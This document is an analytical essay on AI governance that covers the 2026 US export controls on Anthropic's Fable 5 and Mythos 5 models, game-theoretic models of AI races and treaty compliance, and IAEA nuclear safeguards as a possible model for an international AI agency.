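Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of its protections removed. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for all customers.

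The legal power came from export control law. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to the Cyber Security News report *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter to Anthropic cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

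Anthropic could not check nationality and had no easy substitute. An internet address may show roughly where a user is, but the order covered foreign nationals in the United States and did not cover Americans abroad. Many users also reached the models indirectly. As National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, a company's internal tools or autonomous agents may send requests to a model automatically. To comply, that company would need to know which of its employees and contractors the tools served.

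In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, Hoefer (2026) traces part of the problem to export rules, which assume that one party transfers an identifiable thing to another. The rules can deal with sending a file, but they fit awkwardly with a service that answers anyone's questions at any time.

On 26 June, the government eased the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could apply this rule by checking a customer's name against the list, without knowing the nationality of everyone who worked there. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

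Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The immediate dispute therefore ended through negotiation with one company and produced no public rule that others could follow.

The government's information and expertise are harder to assess than its legal power. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's protections. It said the demonstration it saw had found only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access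 to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised that subject.

CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence and that senior political figures fought over the decision. Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. In Lodge and Wegrich's terms, the government had some capacity to analyse the model but coordinated poorly.

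Hoefer argues that the government lacked a published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions. Such a standard could depend on whether a model gives an adversary something new, or only on whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first criterion, since other models could find the same flaws. The second is easier for an agency to apply, because the agency doesn't need to know what every rival model can do, but it could justify restricting almost any frontier model. Hoefer adds that waiting for proof of a new danger may mean acting too late, since nobody can take back a capability that has already spread.

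If the danger was as serious as officials believed, switching off both models was better than doing nothing. The shutdown was quick because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. It would not have worked for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off every American customer, and a narrower restriction became workable only after the order changed.

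### The case against stronger regulators

The more power a regulator has, the more anyone can gain by influencing it. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. They also say that France and Germany weakened the AI Act's requirements for foundation models out of concern for competitiveness. A captured agency can also harm a company's competitors. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the White House before the June letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress but insisted that the decision had not depended on a phone call.

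It is difficult to keep evaluators independent without losing expertise, because the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one. The White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A strict ban on industry experience would exclude many good candidates, while temporary appointments would send officials back to companies they had just assessed. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, which would help outsiders judge a test but would not remove the conflicts.

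The missing tool in the Fable 5 case was a way to establish who was using the model. Building one could mean collecting passports or other proof of nationality from hundreds of millions of people, and an agency could later use the same records to track what they asked the model. According to Biometric Update, what data to collect and how people can challenge a restriction are legal and social questions that technical experts cannot settle. Fusco would limit the extra checks to cases that combine serious cyber capability with foreseeable exposure. This narrow rule would require less personal data and burden small developers less, provided officials did not keep widening the definition.

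Power may also concentrate within the government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

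Defenders of a stronger CAISI can reply that keeping it weak did not stop the government from using a blunt power in June, and that a small technical office with no legal standing was easy to ignore. Congress could write the centre's duties into law, which Transformer argues would help protect it from political influence. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill not yet introduced, would go further and have CAISI license independent organisations to audit developers. It would require developers to have an auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

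A weakness of this reply is that officials might use a more selective tool more often. The shutdown affected every customer, so it was expensive and very visible, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks. Quietly cutting off selected people or companies would probably provoke less resistance. Better means of enforcement therefore increase the need for rules about their use. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

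## Why one country's rules are not enough, and when states keep agreements

A government can regulate developers in its own territory, but it cannot order a foreign rival to slow down. If it delays its own companies while the rival carries on, they could fall behind and the country may still suffer from an AI accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards to keep up with each other. Regulation can sometimes stop such a race inside a country, but this is much harder where no government has authority over all the competitors.

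National rules could even raise global risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower does its own research and also picks up the leader's discoveries, which at first account for 81% of its progress. This benefit fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. That gives the leader some, but not much, room to act alone. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because it slows the leader late, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates for any real country.

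### Whose effort decides the outcome

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems by whose effort decides the outcome. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one successful effort by the most capable country. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of everyone's emissions.

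Some AI risks depend on the weakest participant. If companies in five countries hold a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, criminals would only need to steal the worst-protected copy, and any one of the companies could publish the weights. Some defences outside AI have the same weakness. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that suppliers of synthetic DNA in unregulated countries could become safe havens for dangerous orders, however carefully suppliers elsewhere screen their customers.

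A single successful effort would be enough to provide a reliable method of alignment, since one laboratory could discover it and share it with everyone. The same is true of a fix to widely used software, although other people still have to install it. Reducing fraud and ordinary cybercrime depends more on countries' combined efforts, because each country that prosecutes criminals and secures its networks reduces the total amount of crime a little.

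These categories create different incentives. A rich state may pay for a best single effort alone if the benefit to its own citizens is large enough. When the outcome depends on the weakest participant, most states have reason to do their part as long as the others do, but a poor one may need help. When the outcome depends on the sum of efforts, each country is tempted to leave the work to the rest. Climate change is the usual example. Emissions have kept rising since the 1992 climate convention, and voluntary commitments have mostly been hollow (Barrett et al., 2024).

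A race between leading developers fits none of these three categories well. Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which all states must refrain from something, as a separate problem. As in the weakest-participant case, one country can make the whole effort fail, but here that country may also expect to gain from doing so.

### Two games

Whether states can restrain themselves depends on what each would gain by racing while the other held back. Two simple games illustrate this. In each pair of numbers below, the first is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

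In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by racing alone:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

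The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to hold back if B does, so mutual restraint is stable once both states expect it. But mutual racing is stable too. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 2 + p, so A should hold back only if p is above two-thirds. Good information about B's behaviour might be enough to convince A that p is that high. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would want to race even if it fully trusted its rival, so it would also need to expect a penalty for racing.

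The AI race could be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments believe that the winner would probably lose control of its own system, racing alone has little appeal, as in a stag hunt. If they expect a lasting military advantage at modest risk, they face a prisoner's dilemma. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk sustains perpetual racing between two firms and high risk rules it out. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Scientific work on the size of the risk might therefore both inform an agreement and change which game the two governments think they are playing. They could also disagree, and a government that sees a stag hunt has good reason to worry about a rival that expects a lasting advantage from winning.

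### Models of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

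In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose full safety.

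Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and capability range | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
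| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when µ is larger, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Additional teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks.

This could be a problem for verification, which gives rivals information about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a more encouraging result with a different model. In its model, states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they learn they are close. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead makes victory very likely. Inspectors might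 avoid part of the problem by reporting whether a state kept to a limit without revealing how capable its systems are.

The 2013 model has only one round. Teams cannot wait, learn from accidents, make an agreement or punish anyone who breaks it. They all feel the same enmity towards each other, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two competing states that can each wait before deploying a technology. In each period, a state may gain knowledge, and then decides whether to deploy and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. More knowledge makes a given version safer to deploy. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and each gets −1 after a disaster, where e is less than 1, so both would rather lose than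 have a disaster.

They find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too. A modest safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore tempt both states to deploy technology they would otherwise not have used. Larger improvements reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough.

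According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind stays out of the race if the two states are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But a hostile and fairly capable state that is slightly behind will gamble, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This raises a doubt about policies that hold a rival back just enough to keep it behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in human participants. People who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants in a game risk much less than governments do, but the result suggests that the behaviour does not depend on players being perfectly rational, as the theory assumes.

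The results in *Safety Not Guaranteed* describe the equilibrium with the least risk, so real states could face more. In a middle range, states hold back only if each expects the other to, much as in the stag hunt. For treaties, the model's most important omission is that states don't respond to each other's past actions. Their choices depend on how much each side knows now, so neither can threaten to retaliate for a broken promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing if the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

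### When keeping an agreement pays

States that deal with each other repeatedly can remember cheating and punish it by ending their cooperation. A short calculation shows when this threat is enough to deter cheating. Suppose a state cheats secretly and gains an extra g per period for T periods, until the other side finds out. Cooperation then ends for good, and the cheater loses c in every later period. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period.

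The gains from cheating are worth g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) today, and the later losses are worth c × d^T/(1 − d). The state therefore complies if

g(1 − d^T) ≤ c × d^T

States will keep an agreement only if the gain from breaking it is no more than c × d^T/(1 − d^T). The table gives this limit for d = 0.9. Its last column shows what happens if the gain starts at g and grows by 10% each period, as it might when the technology is improving.

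| Periods before detection | Largest g, constant gain | Largest starting g, gain growing 10% a period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9c | 9c |
| 6 | 1.13c | 0.91c |
| 12 | 0.39c | 0.25c |

If cheating is detected after one period, a state is tempted only when the gain is more than nine times the value of cooperation. When detection takes twelve periods, a gain of less than half the value of cooperation is enough. These figures depend heavily on the discount factor. If a period is a month, d = 0.9 describes an extremely impatient government, which values a benefit a year away at 28% of its present worth. With d = 0.99 and detection after twelve months, the gain would have to exceed about 7.8c. But a leader who expects to lose office soon, or who fears that the race will be over within a year, may well be as impatient as d = 0.9 implies.

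Fast technical progress makes slow inspection more dangerous in two ways. First, the cheater gains more during each month of delay, as in the last column. In 2030, an undetected year of work on AI might be worth much more than an undetected year of work on a missile. Second, progress may reduce c, because a cheater that gets far enough ahead may no longer need anything from the states it deceived. The threat of ending cooperation would then not deter it.

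Gan applies a similar idea to a pause in frontier development. Both countries stop building more capable systems, but chips keep accumulating. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, this takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. The other country has that long to respond, and cooperation requires at least 6.89 months. With less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. The pause reaches that point after 18.9 months.

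Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last up to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If both sides carry out verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last up to 25.5 months. Rivals with equal computing power are harder to hold to an agreement. If a follower is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan compares the result with the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is far longer than any of these limits.

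Both calculations leave out a lot. The simple condition assumes that the other side is sure to discover the cheating after T periods and will then end cooperation, even if that also hurts itself. Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Even where the pause can last, mutual racing remains a possible outcome, so negotiators still have to move the two sides from racing to the pause.

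### What treaties have achieved

In theory, an agreement needs quick detection of violations and a penalty that hurts. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examined whether treaties work in practice. The researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

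Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefits. A few results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the review associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. It associated the GATT, the main post-war trade agreement, with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

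Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, was the only design feature that the review associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to do less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each compromise weakened the text. The published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team planned in advance to compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by trying many comparisons.

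These findings still call for caution because countries choose which treaties to join, so signatories might have behaved differently from non-signatories even without the treaty. The result on enforcement has the same problem, since governments probably accept sanctions only when they already value cooperation highly. Adding sanctions to a treaty that governments barely want might drive them away instead of making them comply.

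The review also converted different outcomes, such as trade flows and child labour, to a common statistical scale. That scale measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large or valuable the effect was. Poirier and Hoffman say that treaties without measured benefits have either failed or not been rigorously studied. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war would have been worthwhile, but its benefit would be hard to detect in a statistical comparison.

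The review covered only treaties between more than two countries, which is its most important gap for AI. It therefore excluded the main arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, the closest precedent for an agreement between two leading AI powers. Its findings are better evidence about a broad AI convention without penalties, and they are discouraging for such a convention.

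### Unable to comply, or unwilling

International lawyers have long disputed whether penalties matter so much. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks money or skilled staff, or the necessary changes take years. Sanctions do not solve these problems and are expensive and politically difficult to use. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred to manage compliance through regular reporting, technical help and discussion of disputes.

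George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with agreements because they promised little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If ten governments that already publish their AI policies sign a treaty requiring them to do so, all ten will comply without changing what they do. A deeper agreement requires larger sacrifices, so each state has more to gain by cheating and the agreement needs stronger enforcement.

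The compliance condition explains this objection. States gain little by breaking a shallow agreement (g is small), so it can survive slow detection and weak penalties. Compliance with it is therefore little evidence that states would keep an agreement to stop a profitable or militarily useful line of research, where g is large.

Chayes and Chayes have a strong case when the problem is a lack of capacity. If a country has no office to receive accident reports, threatening sanctions would not create one, but money and training might. A leading AI power that hides a forbidden training run has plenty of capacity and needs a reason to comply.

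The review by Hoffman and colleagues supports the enforcement side more, but it does not settle the dispute. It found no benefit from oversight and transparency provisions, which Chayes and Chayes valued. But the four design features it compared did not include financial or technical assistance, which is central to Chayes and Chayes's proposal.

### Five security agreements

Case studies can cover what the statistical review left out, including agreements between two countries. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. For each one, it describes the purpose, the powers, how members govern it, and a case in which a state broke or allegedly broke its commitments.

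| Arrangement | How members check each other | Case of non-compliance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections by an international staff | Iran's secret nuclear work, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 | UN sanctions, then a 2015 deal that the US left in 2018 |
| START treaties | Satellites, data exchange and inspections by the other party | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
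| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Loss of some rights in 2021, but Russian vetoes at the UN |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | Members exchange information | Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists | No way to expel a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Voluntary or self-reported information | A secret Soviet weapons programme | Defectors revealed it from 1989 |

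Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and their best evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which began in 1973, employed over 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for weapons. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it. If the Soviet leadership expected the 16 years of secrecy it got, then under the condition above, with yearly periods and d = 0.9, complying was worthwhile only if the gain from cheating was below 0.23c. The convention provided no clear penalty, so c was small, and even a small gain would have made cheating worthwhile.

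Syria shows the limits of verification without enforcement. Investigators found violations, but their parent organisation had to turn to the UN Security Council for serious measures, and Russia protected Syria there. Detecting a violation quickly does little if nobody will impose the penalty. This may also help explain why the review of treaties found that oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

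New START, the most recent of the START treaties, broke down for another reason. Russia stopped admitting inspectors, which the United States could easily see, and its stated reason was Western support for Ukraine, not a complaint about the treaty. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but without inspections each was less able to check the other. An agreement between two powers can fail because of a dispute about something else, and neither the race models nor the simple compliance condition includes this possibility.

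More intrusive checks also have drawbacks for governments. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection in 2001 of a verification protocol for biological weapons partly to concern about companies' secrets. The American ambassador also objected that a violator could hide its work at undeclared sites. A protocol can expose the secrets of companies that comply and still miss a government's secret laboratory.

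Comparing the five cases helps show how design choices affect the quantities in the compliance condition, but it cannot show what would have happened without the treaties and was not meant to. Short-notice inspections reduce T. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also help members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry, which raises c because a state has more to lose if it is excluded. Reserving access to advanced AI models for participants might have the same effect.

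Choosing which states to include is harder. Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement need every member's consent, so any one state can block them. A pact between the two leading AI powers could cover the race between them, but not a developer in a third country who published a dangerous model. Bringing that country in would mean offering it something or giving it a say in the rules.

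## Inspecting and accounting: the nuclear model

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) brought in almost every country by offering something in return. It took effect in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to countries outside the five only under IAEA safeguards, so a country that wants a nuclear industry has a practical reason to accept inspection.

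The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have the duty that other members have to open their nuclear industries to inspection. Each lets the IAEA inspect some civilian sites, but not its weapons programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. The exemption for the five makes the model awkward to copy for AI, because an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and the IAEA inspects little in either.

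### Declaring and counting

A state begins by declaring all its nuclear material and giving the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it. It then keeps accounts and reports changes, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. This is fairly easy at a power station, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract plutonium, because inspectors have to measure liquids and powders, and every measurement has some error.

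The aim is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025).

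For each period, the accounts give a figure for material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kg of nuclear material, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 217 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, it may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it.

Large plants make missing material difficult to detect. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and its yearly balance has an uncertainty of 1%, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors who tolerate a false alarm in 5% of years must set the alarm threshold at an apparent loss of about 132 kg.

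| Plutonium taken during the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

Taking enough plutonium for one bomb barely changes the chance of an alarm. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised the same problem in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990). Balancing the accounts every month would help detect a sudden theft. If the uncertainty is still 1% of the material handled, which is about 667 kg a month, the accounts would have a 95% chance of revealing a loss of 22 kg. But someone who took 8 kg evenly over the year would remove less than 0.7 kg a month, well within that uncertainty.

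### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records who moved what. A broken seal on a plutonium store is suspicious even if the accounts balance. Neither can stop a government from taking the material, but both make it harder to do so unnoticed.

IAEA inspectors visit facilities to count items, take samples and check equipment. In 2024, they carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). The agency could draw full conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other fifteen still followed old rules for countries with little nuclear material, which limit what inspectors can verify. By June 2025, the number of states with safeguards agreements in force had risen to 191 (IAEA, 2025).

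If inspectors find a serious problem, the director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can declare a state in non-compliance, tell it to fix the problem, withdraw the agency's technical help and report the state to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The NPT allows these same five countries to have nuclear weapons. Two political bodies therefore have to act on a technical finding before the UN penalises anyone.

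### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked only declared material at declared sites, and they found it where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings of a complex that the inspectors visited regularly. The secret came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to give up the programme. Inspectors then gained much wider access, destroyed the main facilities and removed the uranium that Iraq could have used in a bomb.

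Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within months, but this did not prevent it from building a bomb. When its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the government declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples showed that there had been several operations, and American satellite photographs suggested that the country was hiding nuclear waste at two sites. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions at that point. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the programme but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

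South Africa, by contrast, needed to prove that it was hiding nothing. In 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors studied old production records, interviewed staff and visited the sites they asked to see. At first, their estimates of past uranium production did not exactly match the declared stock, but the IAEA eventually concluded that the two were consistent. The measurements were no more precise than in other countries, but the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

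The failure in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. However, each state decides whether to sign, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

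Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects the nuclear analogy but describes the IAEA as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the 1980s. It credits the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere except North Korea, including, "thus far", in Iran. Later events have made the judgement about Iran much harder to defend.

### Iran after June 2025

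Iran shows how the procedure works when a government stops cooperating. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the 2015 nuclear deal suspended those measures, but they took effect again in 2025.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board declared Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. That day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection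 procedures in September, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. This chronology comes from the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. Up to about 265 kg of this was uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* adds that nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, though the agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site.

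The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, yet 17 months after the first strikes, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. In November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA can no longer say that Iran has not diverted uranium to a weapon, though none of this proves that it has. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement for four Western governments, noted in June that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to check.

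In September 2026, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any sanctions, so AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic. Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access impossible, while its president offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In November, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let the inspectors back in.

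The attacks seriously damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended the inspections that kept track of its uranium. A government that expects more attacks has a reason to hide whatever remains. Some AI proposals could create the same incentive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on vital AI infrastructure deters each country from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). If declaring a data centre helped a rival target it, governments might prefer not to declare it.

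### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In spring 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They wanted an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. That June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create it. Both ideas would let development continue under supervision.

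Belfield (2024) gives the most detailed design of this kind in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards, check compliance, and help countries gain access to AI and its benefits. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate to promote the technology and prevent dangerous uses. Members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would penalize any state that did not meet the agency's standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to it. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not avoid the penalty for long by stockpiling them.

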